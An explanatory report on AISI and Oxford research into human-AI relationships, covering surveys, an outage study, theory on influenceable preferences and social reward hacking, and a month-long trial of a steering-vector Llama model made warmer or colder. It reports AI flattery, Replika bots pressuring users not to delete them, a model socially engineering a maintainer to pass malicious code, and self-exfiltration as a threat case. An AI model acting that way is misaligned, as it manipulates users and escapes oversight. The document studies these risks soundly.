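# The UK AI Security Institute's research on socioaffective alignment and human-AI relationships

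## Who does this research, and why does a government institute study relationships with AI?

Some people treat an AI system as a friend, a confidant or a partner. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford study how these relationships affect users: whether they grow attached, end up better or worse off, or change their beliefs. Hannah Rose Kirk and Christopher Summerfield, who have positions at both institutions, have done much of the work. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), they argue for judging an AI partly by its social and emotional effects on its user. Kirk then led a month-long trial that measured some of these effects. It was published later in 2025, with Summerfield as a senior author.

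Alignment is generally the problem of getting an AI system to behave as people want. The AI Security Institute sometimes defines it more narrowly. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes alignment as ensuring that AI systems "always follow user instructions", even if the systems are more powerful than humans. Neither definition clearly covers a user who gets what they ask for every day but is worse off after six months.

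That case matters because developers commonly train chatbots by showing people several replies, asking which they prefer, and adjusting the model to make replies of the preferred kind more likely. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, point out that this training rewards approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people use the system for months. Raters can prefer a reply that charms or flatters even if it does the user no good later on.

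Kirk and colleagues call people's bonds with AI parasocial relationships. In a parasocial relationship, a person feels a bond that the other party does not share. The usual example is a television viewer who feels that they know a presenter. The term fits AI slightly less well because a chatbot, unlike a presenter, replies, which probably makes it easier to forget that the bond is one-sided.

### A security institute with a Human Influence team

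The UK government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, best known for testing the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ties the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and rules out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. The announcement doesn't mention companionship, and personal conversations with a chatbot do look like an odd subject for a security body.

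The AI Security Institute (AISI) studies relationships with AI as part of a broader risk area, human influence, which covers the use of AI to "manipulate, persuade, deceive, or imperceptibly influence humans". This is one of six risk areas in the institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025. In choosing these areas, AISI says it considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government-backed body is the right one to work on remedies.

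In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about her AISI team's research, Anna Gausen gives two further reasons. First, the problem is urgent, because there are already reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy belief that involve AI influence, and researchers still understand the causal links poorly. Second, influencing people is a step in many other dangers. An AI system trying to copy itself out of a company's servers, for example, might need an employee's help. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a similar case from the institute's own testing in summer 2026, in which a model used social engineering to try to get malicious code past the maintainer of an open-source project.

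The second reason is a good reason to study deception and persuasion. It supports work on companionship only indirectly, to the extent that weeks of friendly conversation make a person easier to persuade. Scale is probably a better reason for a government to study relationships with AI. Many people now use AI this way, so even a low rate of serious harm would mean many people harmed.

### What counts as influence, and how to measure it

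Gausen defines human influence as an AI system leading a person to do, believe or feel something that they otherwise would not have. This definition is broad and doesn't require harm, so it includes a chatbot persuading someone to see a doctor. Any claim that an influence is harmful therefore needs a separate argument, and usually separate measurements of outcomes such as well-being.

The team divides the ability to influence people into three capabilities. Deception is deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. Persuasion is directly convincing a user to adopt a belief or take an action. Relationship-seeking is producing replies that encourage the user to treat the AI as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions. Gausen stresses that the three often occur together. An AI might lie to win a user over, or use its rapport with the user and what it has learned about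 them to persuade them more effectively. At the time of her talk, nearly 100,000 people had taken part in the team's trials: about 77,000 in persuasion research, 16,000 in games that tested deception and only 3,500 in research on relationships, though many of those 3,500 came back every weekday for a month.

There are several ways to measure such things, and Gausen ranks five by cost and complexity:

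1. Refusal benchmarks, which check whether a model complies when someone asks it to influence a user in unacceptable ways.
2. Automated conversations of many turns, in which a second program plays the user.
3. Red teaming, in which experts try to provoke the bad behaviour.
4. Analysis of real chat logs after release.
5. Randomised controlled trials with human participants.

Most researchers use the first two because they are practical to repeat regularly. She objects that they measure the model, while influence happens in a person. An automated test can detect a persuasive argument in a model's reply, but how well the argument works depends on who reads it, what they already thought and the context in which they meet the AI. It also depends on how long they have been talking to it, since influence can build up with repeated exposure. A simulated user does not form attachments, at least not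 in a way that tells researchers much about people.

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to different treatments, here different versions of an AI, and compare the groups afterwards. Random assignment matters because people who choose AI companions differ from people who do not. If heavy users of companion apps are lonelier than average, the apps may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought out the apps. It is hard to tell which from a survey. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment very likely caused the difference.

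Gausen calls such trials the gold standard for this question, and that seems right for establishing cause and effect, but they are slow. Kirk and colleagues collected their data between April and June 2025, using an open model far smaller than the leading systems of the time, and those systems have changed a great deal since. Developers can run an automated test on every new model before release, but not a month-long trial, so automated tests will stay in use. A sensible role for trials is to find out which of the behaviours those tests detect affect people.

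### What people said they wanted in 2024

The team's first public study in this area was an opinion survey. In March 2024 AISI and the polling company Deltapoll asked 1,583 UK adults about chatbots that behave like humans, and analysed 1,498 of the responses. AISI published the results that September as *Should AI systems behave like people?*, and thanked Kirk, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, for her comments. By then OpenAI had demonstrated a voice version of GPT-4o that laughed, teased and flirted with users. AISI said it was worried about the Eliza effect, the tendency of people to believe they have a personal connection with a program that produces fluent language, because this could leave them open to political or commercial manipulation.

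Respondents rated statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Because people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, half the sample saw each statement and half saw its opposite. The analysts then reversed the scores for one set so that the answers could be compared. They also reweighted the sample to match the census.

| Question | More sceptical of human-like AI | Less sceptical |
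| --- | --- | --- |
| Should it be clear in customer service whether the agent is human? | 68% yes | 16% no |
| May a chatbot express joy or loneliness? | 61% no | 19% yes |
| May a chatbot say that it is "happy to help"? | 26% no | 52% yes |
| Are relationships with AI acceptable if they relieve loneliness, say? | 65% no | 17% yes |
| Should chatbots be stiff and formal? | 48% yes | 22% no |

Opinion was firmest on relationships, where "strongly agree" was the most common answer to every sceptical statement. On whether an AI can be immoral or take the blame for what it does, the most common answer was "neither" or "don't know". People who had used chatbots were more relaxed than others about phrases such as "I think" and "happy to help". Familiarity may soften people's views, or those who dislike chatbots may just avoid them. The preference for openness has had some follow-up. In June 2026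 the team released RealityTest, a benchmark that checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

The respondents gave these views on text chatbots in early 2024, when about a third of them had never used one. Their views on what should be allowed in general are also a poor guide to what people do when they are upset and have a chatbot open on their phone.

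### How many people do it

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. (The report's opening summary rounds the 33% up to "over a third".) Kirk and colleagues give the same percentages, but they use the same survey, so this is not independent confirmation. The 2,028 participants had signed up for the month-long trial and answered the questions before it began.

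Among people who reported any of this use, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used an AI made specifically for companionship. The odds of such use fell by about 2% with each year of age, so they were roughly half as high for someone 35 years older. Heavy users of AI in general were 11 times as likely as others to have sought these interactions.

The 33% figure combines people who once asked ChatGPT for advice after an argument with people who talk to an AI partner every night. The daily figure is closer to what most people would call a relationship, but 4% of this sample is only about 80 people. The participants came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies, and the sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but not necessarily in other ways. People who do paid online studies and are willing to sign up for a month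 of talking to an AI are probably more at ease with AI than the average adult, so the national figures for spring 2025 may well have been lower.

The 2024 and 2025 surveys are also consistent with each other. The 65% of adults who disapprove of relationships with AI need not include any of the 33% who have used AI for support or company. If some people are in both groups, many of them presumably don't consider asking an assistant for advice a relationship.

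The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports on a newer survey, partly funded by AISI, of 2,000 UK adults in December 2025. Of those who regularly used language models, the technology behind chatbots, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, and a quarter had what they considered meaningful conversations with them at least occasionally. The 31% is not directly comparable with the earlier 33%, because it is a share of regular users rather than of all participants, and the newer question also covered help with decisions. The two figures therefore don't show whether such use increased, as the title suggests, or stayed the same.

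### What happens when the service goes down

AISI researchers looked for signs of dependence in a Reddit forum of about 2.5 million users devoted to Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters. The forum normally gets about 33 posts an hour. The researchers found that during an outage on 10 June, posting rose to more than 30 times that rate and negative posts spiked. In many posts from outages, users described what they presented as symptoms of withdrawal, such as anxiety, depression and restlessness. Some wrote of lost sleep or neglected responsibilities, and some asked other users for support.

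The timing strengthens this evidence because users did not choose when the app would fail, so it is reasonable to think that the outage caused the surge. The posts, which no researcher prompted, also show that some people find it painful to lose a companion app.

The posts cannot show how many users were distressed. Users who weren't bothered left no trace, and even if a thousand posts each came from a different person, that would be one forum user in 2,500. Some of the surge must be people checking whether the app was down for everyone. Users of online games also complain loudly during outages, and without a comparison of that kind, the volume of posts does not separate attachment from annoyance. Talk of "withdrawal" on a forum may be literal, exaggerated or a joke, and it is not a diagnosis. The posters are also fans of a dedicated companion app, while most people who seek emotional support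 from AI use a general assistant. Kirk and colleagues describe reports of distress during outages as circumstantial, and the trial was partly an attempt to get better evidence.

AISI also funds outside research on companion apps. In November 2025, Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* (2025) announced AISI funding for a project on the design of AI companions, led by Maribeth Rauh, with a report planned for 2026. Her team set out to examine questions that an experiment varying only how warmly a model talks would mostly miss: whether companion apps use deceptive interface design, how their conversations escalate engagement and foster emotional dependence, and what the apps do in practice with the personal data users give them.

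## What is socioaffective alignment, and does the argument for it hold?

Socioaffective alignment is how well an AI's behaviour serves its user, taking into account the social and emotional effects that each has on the other. Kirk and Summerfield, with Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, Bertie Vidgen and Scott Hale, proposed the term in a February 2025 preprint and a journal article that May. They ran no experiment, but argue that people will increasingly feel they have relationships with AI systems, and that these relationships will change what people want. If so, most alignment methods are wrong to assume that what people want stays the same.

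### Why people respond to a program as if it were someone

The first part of the argument starts from old evidence. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, used simple preprogrammed rules to imitate a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people preferred computers that flattered them or matched their personality.

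According to computers-are-social-actors theory, which grew out of such work, people respond socially to a machine only if it gives social cues, such as a greeting or a joke, and they perceive it as having agency. Perceived agency means that people take the machine to be the source of a message and not just a channel for someone else's. A phone doesn't meet this second condition, however many hours a day its owner spends on it, but a modern chatbot easily meets both.

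A social response is not yet a relationship. Kirk and Summerfield take three marks of a relationship from social psychology:

- **Interdependence:** what each party does affects how things turn out for the other.
- **Irreplaceability:** the relationship would lose its character if someone else took one party's place.
- **Continuity:** the exchanges form a series, in which earlier ones affect later ones.

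"Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" argues that the user's perception of a relationship is what matters, and that whether the AI feels anything is largely irrelevant. This seems right for the paper's purpose, since one-sided bonds between humans also affect behaviour and well-being.

In early 2025 most chatbots started each conversation afresh, so they had little of any of the three. The authors expected personalisation and agency to change that. An AI that remembers a user and adapts to them is harder to replace, and its conversations follow on from one another. An AI that also carries out tasks for the user gives them more reasons to depend on it. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) describes systems that now keep memories across sessions and track a user's goals over long periods. Experiments are needed to test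 whether such features deepen attachment. Most of the studies behind this part of the argument lasted a single session, as its authors point out. In 2025, the claim that people who respond socially to computers will also bond with them over months was therefore partly a forecast.

### Preferences that the AI can change

In standard alignment, developers specify or learn what people want (the reward function) and then collect feedback on whether the AI provides it (the reward signal). To keep the problem manageable, researchers usually assume that what people want is stable, fixed in advance and independent of the AI. But a relationship with an AI can change what the user wants. It can also change how they judge what the AI provides, because people take advice more readily from those they feel close to.

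Kirk and Summerfield draw here on Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), whose paper *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* states the problem mathematically. The paper replaces the single reward function $R$ with a family of functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ represents the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change $\theta$. The same event can score well under one $\theta$ and badly under another, so someone has to choose which $\theta$ to use when scoring it.

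An invented example shows why the choice matters. Ruth starts using an assistant to plan her work, and wants a little friendly chat but no more. The assistant could keep to that. Or it could ask after her troubles every evening, in which case, after four weeks, she comes to want long conversations every night. Suppose she would rate a week of each like this:

| | Light chat | Nightly companionship |
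| --- | --- | --- |
| By her first preference | +3 | −2 |
| By her later preference | +1 | +5 |

Over 26 weeks, nightly companionship scores −52 by her first preference and light chat scores 78, so the assistant has failed her. By her later preference, companionship scores 130 and light chat 26, so the assistant has done very well. If each week is instead scored by what she wants at the time, companionship gets four weeks at −2 and 22 weeks at +5, for a total of 102, while light chat still gets 78. A system that maximised this total would therefore choose companionship and change what she wants, without anyone having intended it.

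Looking further ahead makes the problem worse in this example. Over ten weeks, light chat scores higher than companionship, 30 to 22, and companionship only overtakes it after week 14. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a long enough horizon makes changing a person worthwhile if the changed person is on average easier to satisfy. Short horizons have a different problem, because clickbait brings immediate gains and loses the user's trust only later.

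Recommender systems have already gone through something like this. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms moved from maximising clicks to maximising "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether users kept coming back. That measure would count the Ruth who talks to her assistant every night as a success.

Friends, books and adverts also change people's preferences, so the objection must rest on more than influence. Training can favour whatever replies make a person easier to satisfy, whereas nobody trains Ruth's friends on her ratings. This part of the argument holds, because if an AI can change the standard by which people judge it, meeting that standard is not enough to show that it serves them. The same is true of recommender systems. A felt relationship is supposed to make the influence stronger, but how much stronger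 has to be measured.

### Social reward hacking

In AI safety, reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The usual example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it has more to clean up. Kirk and Summerfield define social reward hacking as an AI using social and emotional cues to win short-term rewards, such as high ratings or longer chats, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

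One of the paper's examples is flattery, which training on approval tends to produce. Another is emotional pressure not to leave. Chatbots on Replika, a companion app, have tried to talk users out of deleting it. The paper connects this pressure with corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to correct or shut down an AI without resistance. Even a companion that doesn't resist could be hard to shut down if losing it would break its users' hearts.

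The word "hacking" fits some of these cases better than others. The robot defeats its designers' purpose, while an app that keeps a lonely person talking until two in the morning may be doing what its maker hoped. Kirk and Summerfield count deliberate design of this kind as hacking, but suggest that unintended cases may be the most worrying because they are harder to identify and guard against. In both cases the definition depends on a separate account of what is good for the user in the long run, without which we can't tell whether the assistant has hacked Ruth or just become good company.

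### Three dilemmas and three needs

The paper's socioaffective view focuses on conflicts within one person, whereas the sociotechnical view focuses on institutions, markets and conflicts between groups. The paper identifies three of these internal conflicts and connects each with a need from Basic Psychological Needs Theory, a theory of what people require to do well.

| Dilemma | Need | How an AI might help | How it might harm |
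| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present against future well-being | Competence: being able to master things | Supporting a hard goal despite some discomfort | Doing so much that the user's skills fade |
| Where the user's will ends and the AI's influence begins | Autonomy: making choices that are one's own | Sorting through too much information | Steering someone who trusts it |
| AI companionship against human bonds | Relatedness: feeling connected to others | Relieving loneliness | Making human company seem like too much effort |

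The needs matter to the argument because they provide a standard that doesn't automatically change when preferences do. For Ruth, one would ask whether she can still plan her own work, whether she would approve of how her evenings changed if she saw it clearly, and whether she still sees her friends. The answers are better evidence of whether the assistant is good for her than either set of ratings.

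They still don't amount to a decision procedure. An assistant could make Ruth less lonely and less independent at the same time, and the authors give no weights for such trade-offs. Psychologists also often measure these needs by asking people how they feel, so an AI that changes how Ruth feels could change her answers too. A count of how often she sees her friends would be harder to distort.

### Who decides what is good for the user?

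An AI that withholds what people ask for, for their own good, could be called paternalistic. Kirk and Summerfield want it to persuade by sound argument, and only when the user wants that. They also ask for tools that help people notice patterns in the relationship that they "would not reflectively endorse", so users would still judge for themselves, but with better information.

Others have since developed this reply. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, distinguish between people authorising a system to hold them to their own higher goals and experts imposing goals on them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. The user would choose between a concierge that does as asked, a collaborator that thinks things through with them and a coach that challenges them. The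 AI would have to briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

Consent solves only part of the problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. She consented to both, so her consent doesn't settle which instruction the assistant should follow. An opt-in mode will also probably attract people who already worry about their use of AI and miss many others who should. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels steer people even when they are free to choose.

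A better answer to the charge of paternalism is probably that no alternative is neutral. A system trained on approval already influences what its users want, by a standard they didn't choose. That is a good reason to ask developers, as Denton and colleagues do, to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. It doesn't show that any particular account of well-being is correct.

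### The company behind the companion

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, use the idea of socioaffective alignment but focus on the companies behind companion apps. They describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox" in which a firm that sells companionship can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. Many companion apps are free at first and charge for extras such as romantic content, so a more attached user is worth more. They cite an investment firm's estimate that these apps earn about three US cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. They also argue that loneliness has social causes, including the decline of public care, that a consumer product does not address.

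Kirk and Summerfield can reply that their close-up view complements the wider one, and that they do mention firms exploiting users for profit. That division of labour is reasonable, but a company that learns its product is bad for people still needs a reason to change it. Better evaluation doesn't provide that reason unless regulators or customers act on the results.

Muldoon and Parke's economic critique leaves out general-purpose assistants because the financial incentives differ, but most of the UK trial participants who had turned to AI for support or company had used a general-purpose assistant. The companies that make these assistants probably face some of the same pressure, given the retention targets and usage-based pricing that Anderson and colleagues point to.

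Lange's more basic objection is that an AI companionship, unlike a human friendship, involves a third party. The provider can rewrite or withdraw the companion and doesn't answer for it within the relationship. In February 2023 Replika's maker removed sexual role-play from the app, and users then described their companions as "cold" and "a different person". Lange concludes that better alignment alone cannot solve this, which seems right, because a companion could support all three needs until its maker retires it. Kirk and Summerfield discuss the grief that follows such changes, but they define the system that needs aligning as the AI and its user, which makes the provider's power easy to overlook.

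A provider's power to alter a companion can also protect users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT much more flattering, then reversed it within days. A companion that its maker could not alter would come closer to Lange's conditions for a sound relationship, but would be much harder to correct when it did harm. Lange objects to providers encouraging people to treat a product as a friend while keeping this power over it. A provider could therefore make the product less like a friend, or accept outside limits on how it uses the power.

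### Should the standard depend on the AI's role?

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Gabriel, use an example to show how much the right reply depends on a chatbot's role. Someone tells a chatbot that they are lonely and have no one to talk to, and it replies that it has to change the subject. This looks like a fault in a wellness app but a sensible limit in a maths tutor. The paper describes relationships by how far people expect them to involve care, fair exchange, hierarchy and sex or romance.

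In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) propose measuring what people expect from AI in each role. Earlier research on human relationships suggests this could work. A representative sample of Americans expected a lot of care between siblings and little hierarchy or exchange. Profiles like this one predicted how other people judged particular acts within each relationship.

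This raises a difficulty for the three needs, which look the same for every product, because nobody expects tax software to make them feel connected to others. The best reply is that a person's life as a whole has to meet these needs, and the tax software only has to avoid getting in the way. On that reading, the two approaches fit together well, since we can use an AI's role to help settle what it should do and the three needs to help check how the user is doing.

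Roles are not a fixed standard either, because a general assistant can be a tutor at one time and a confidant at another. An AI that changes a user's preferences can also change which role they want it to play. Ruth, for example, wanted a work planner and ended up with a companion. Reinecke and colleagues also note that finding out which norms people apply to AI doesn't settle whether they should apply them.

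### Is the idea precise enough to use?

Socioaffective alignment is precise enough to test one part at a time. Researchers can choose outcomes in advance, such as loneliness or time spent with friends, and measure them in a randomised trial like Kirk's. Another team could choose other outcomes and reach a different conclusion about the same AI, but that is true of much research on well-being.

Training is harder because it needs an objective to maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate objectives and find that each either risks rewarding undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences would protect Ruth, but it would also have a therapy chatbot keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user endorsed at the start. Scoring by the person's final preferences allows almost any influence, as long as the person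 ends up approving.

One of the most cautious candidate rules permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing. If light chat counts as doing nothing, this rules out Ruth's nightly companion. The same numbers could describe a fitness coach if the columns in her table were relabelled "light exercise" and "hard training". Many people would then want the coach to succeed, but the rule would still forbid the coaching. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that the right answer can change while the mathematics stays the same. The judgement about which influence is legitimate therefore has to come from outside the mathematics.

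Kirk and Summerfield do not claim to have solved this. They call for formal work on when an AI causally influences someone, studies of real users, and tools that make unhealthy patterns visible. Carroll and colleagues add that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences, so an AI might too. For now, developers can check for socioaffective alignment after training a model, but nobody has shown how to train for it directly.

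Anderson and colleagues have made the most concrete training proposals so far. The one that needs the fewest resources is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement. Another, which needs more, is to train a second model to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will turn out. The one that needs the most is to compare whole conversations by the regret or clarity that people report afterwards.

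They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a possible partner's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once. After several weeks of such answers, the user may have put off looking honestly at the situation, though no single reply was clearly wrong. A longer-term signal could detect this, but it would still rely on reports from someone the AI has been influencing, and the user may regret nothing.

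### How work in 2026 has used it

Researchers have adopted the idea faster as a way to describe a problem than as a method for addressing it. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, cite the 2025 paper on how people come to treat AI as a participant in a relationship, and extend the worry about short-term ratings to thinking skills, identity and society. Anderson and colleagues present their well-being mode as a complement to the socioaffective view.

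Other researchers are building tools. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which also cites the 2025 paper, covers ways to classify and detect relational risks in AI companionship. *CompanionSim* (2026) uses synthetic data to evaluate human-like behaviour in AI relationships. Kirk and Summerfield, however, had asked for research on real interactions instead of simulated ones. Evidence from real users is hard to trace to a particular model behaviour. According to Denton and colleagues, it usually becomes available after developers have built the model and rarely affects how they train it.

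## Does an AI that seeks a relationship make people attached to it?

A relationship-seeking AI makes people slightly more attached to it on average. In the month-long trial, people with a relationship-seeking AI were sadder when conversations ended than people with a relationship-avoiding one, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They were also more inclined to look for AI companionship afterwards. It is harder to say whether this is the beginning of dependence, though Kirk and colleagues (2025) see early signs of dependence in nearly a quarter of participants.

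### Making one model warmer or colder

For the trial, the researchers needed versions of an AI that differed, as nearly as possible, only in how strongly they sought a relationship. They started with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta whose internal workings anyone can alter. Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. A steering vector is a list of the same length that can be added to the activations at one layer to push the model's reply in one direction, or subtracted to push it in the opposite direction.

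To train the vector, the team had three language models write messages from imaginary users, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They ended up with about 16,000 such pairs. Some followed a warm conversation and some a cold one, so that the vector would work in either. Training then looked for the vector $v$ that minimised the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(d\beta\,[\Delta(r_T)-\Delta(r_O)]\big)$$

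$r_T$ is the relationship-seeking reply and $r_O$ is the avoiding one. $\Delta(r)$ is how much adding $dv$ to the activations raises the log-probability of reply $r$, where $d$ is randomly +1 or −1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This quantity is small for both values of $d$ if adding the vector favours $r_T$ over $r_O$ and subtracting it does the reverse, so the same vector can steer the model in either direction.

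The team tried nine layers and chose layer 31, which gave the best balance between control over the behaviour and coherent replies. They steer the model by changing the activations $a$ at that layer to $a + \lambda v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and λ is its multiplier. At λ = 0 the model is ordinary Llama. At higher values it jokes, expresses feelings, claims experiences of its own and shows interest in the user's life. It also flatters more, so raising λ changes several behaviours at once.

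Steering gave more control over a model's friendliness than prompting did, though prompting would have been simpler. On a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, each unit of intensity raised the steered model's score by 2.39 points, compared with 1.83 for a prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for a prompted GPT-4o. The prompted models also changed more when simulated users asked for a less friendly style midway through a conversation. Their scores fell by about 4 points, while the steered model's moved by less than 0.25.

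The researchers ran that last test at multipliers of ±1.5, stronger than any in the trial, so participants may have been able to influence the milder versions more. Unsteered Llama was about as easy to persuade as the prompted models. For this reason, the main analysis compares the positive multipliers with the negative ones and leaves out the unsteered model (λ = 0).

The comparison was between a steered Llama and prompted models from other companies, so it doesn't show that steering is better in general. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) compared the two methods more broadly in *Psychological steering of large language models*. Steering beat prompting in 11 of 14 models, and combining them beat either alone in 13. For the trial, it probably matters more that people noticed the difference between versions. In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with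 the multiplier, while coherence hardly changed.

### Who talked to which AI

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants a multiplier of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomised whether the person discussed emotional and personal topics or UK policy debates, and whether the AI could access that person's earlier conversations. This made 20 combinations, with an average of about 100 people in each. Each day's conversation lasted five to ten minutes, and 89% of participants finished the month.

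In a separate study, another 1,506 people from the same pool had one conversation and took a final survey a month later. Their results help distinguish the effects of a month of use from those of a first conversation. But the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, so comparisons across them are weaker evidence than comparisons within the trial.

### People liked it less as the weeks went on

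Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a long-term smoker can enjoy cigarettes less than they once did and still crave them. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar split with AI. They measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was, and wanting mainly by separation distress.

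| Measure, on a 0–100 scale | Average lead of relationship-seeking over relationship-avoiding AI |
| --- | --- |
| Engagingness | 7.40 |
| Likeability | 5.44 |
| Helpfulness | 0.22 (no clear difference) |
| Separation distress | 6.04 |
| Perceived understanding | 10.34 |
| Reliance | 2.71 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | 2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.83 |

After the first session, people rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI. By session 20, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19, so the rise accounts for slightly more than half of the change.

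Developers who train on first impressions therefore risk social reward hacking, because raters who see a reply once will overstate how much people will value its warmth a month later. The ratings would still have correctly favored the warmer models, which people still found more engaging after four weeks. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the warmer models' lead would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but nobody measured that.

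The researchers suggest that developers could build more functional models that people grow to like. They also point out that participants were paid to come back each day. A real user who finds a chatbot cold at first may not return.

### Attachment rose, but feeling understood did not

Separation distress increased by 1.92 points a week across all versions of the AI, and faster with warmer ones. The difference between the coldest and warmest versions was small, at about 1.2 points a week, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the AI. They may not have noticed their attachment until then. They may also have understood the question differently that week, and reported sadness about the end of a month-long study rather than the end of a conversation.

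Perceived understanding, a measure of how connected to the AI and understood by it people felt, fell by 1.70 points a week, and fell faster with warmer models. We would expect it to grow in a good friendship. The researchers conclude that the AI creates a desire for company that it doesn't satisfy. This conclusion may be too strong, because people who used warm models still felt considerably better understood at the end than people who used cold ones.

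On some measures, the topic of conversation mattered more than whether the AI sought a relationship. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.61 points compared with political ones, about three times the effect of a relationship-seeking AI. Part of this gap probably comes from how reliance was measured. The measure included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice, and someone who has been debating policy has less reason to do either.

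People were comfortable sharing personal information whichever version of the AI they had, with an average rating of 68.2 out of 100. Discussing emotional topics raised their comfort further, by 4.15 points at the start of the month and 9.26 points at the end. A company may therefore not need to make its chatbot especially warm for people to confide in it.

At the end of the trial, people who had talked to relationship-seeking AI also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.83 points after adjusting for their answers before the trial. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. The people most distressed at separation had the strongest intentions, which fits the researchers' worry that using these systems creates demand for more of them. However, the link between distress and intention is only a correlation, and people who intend to seek AI companionship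 may not do so.

In the first version of the paper, heavy users of AI reported 11.4 points more separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it. But in 104 tests, no group clearly responded more strongly than others to the combination of warm AI and emotional topics. Heavy users seem to become more attached to chatbots of any kind.

### Saying goodbye

All of these measures are self-reported, so the team added a test of behaviour. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra money.

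After a month, 44% chose to say goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-conversation study. The odds of saying goodbye doubled, from 28 against 72 to 44 against 56, but the probability was only about 1.6 times as high. People who had stayed for four weeks may also have been more willing to give the study a few extra minutes.

There is weaker evidence that an AI's warmth affects whether people say goodbye to it. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking AI, but they were also common with the coldest version, and the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was not significant. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people were curious how such an impersonal system would respond. In support of this, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other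 versions. But if curiosity explains goodbyes to the coldest AI, it presumably explains some of the goodbyes to warmer ones too. Still, people who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9), so the choice probably partly reflects attachment.

### Moderate warmth had the largest effect

Liking, attachment and future demand all peaked near λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. The researchers suspect that people are put off when a machine expresses too much emotion or claims to have had life experiences. They tested only 0, 0.5 and 1 on the positive side of the scale, so the true peak could be some distance from 0.5.

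To compare real systems with the steered Llama, the researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model matched the steered Llama at a steering strength of λ = 0.28, roughly midway between no steering and the strength with the largest effects. The test used single replies, so the trend doesn't show how the models behave over weeks of conversation, and it doesn't include the models that most people now use.

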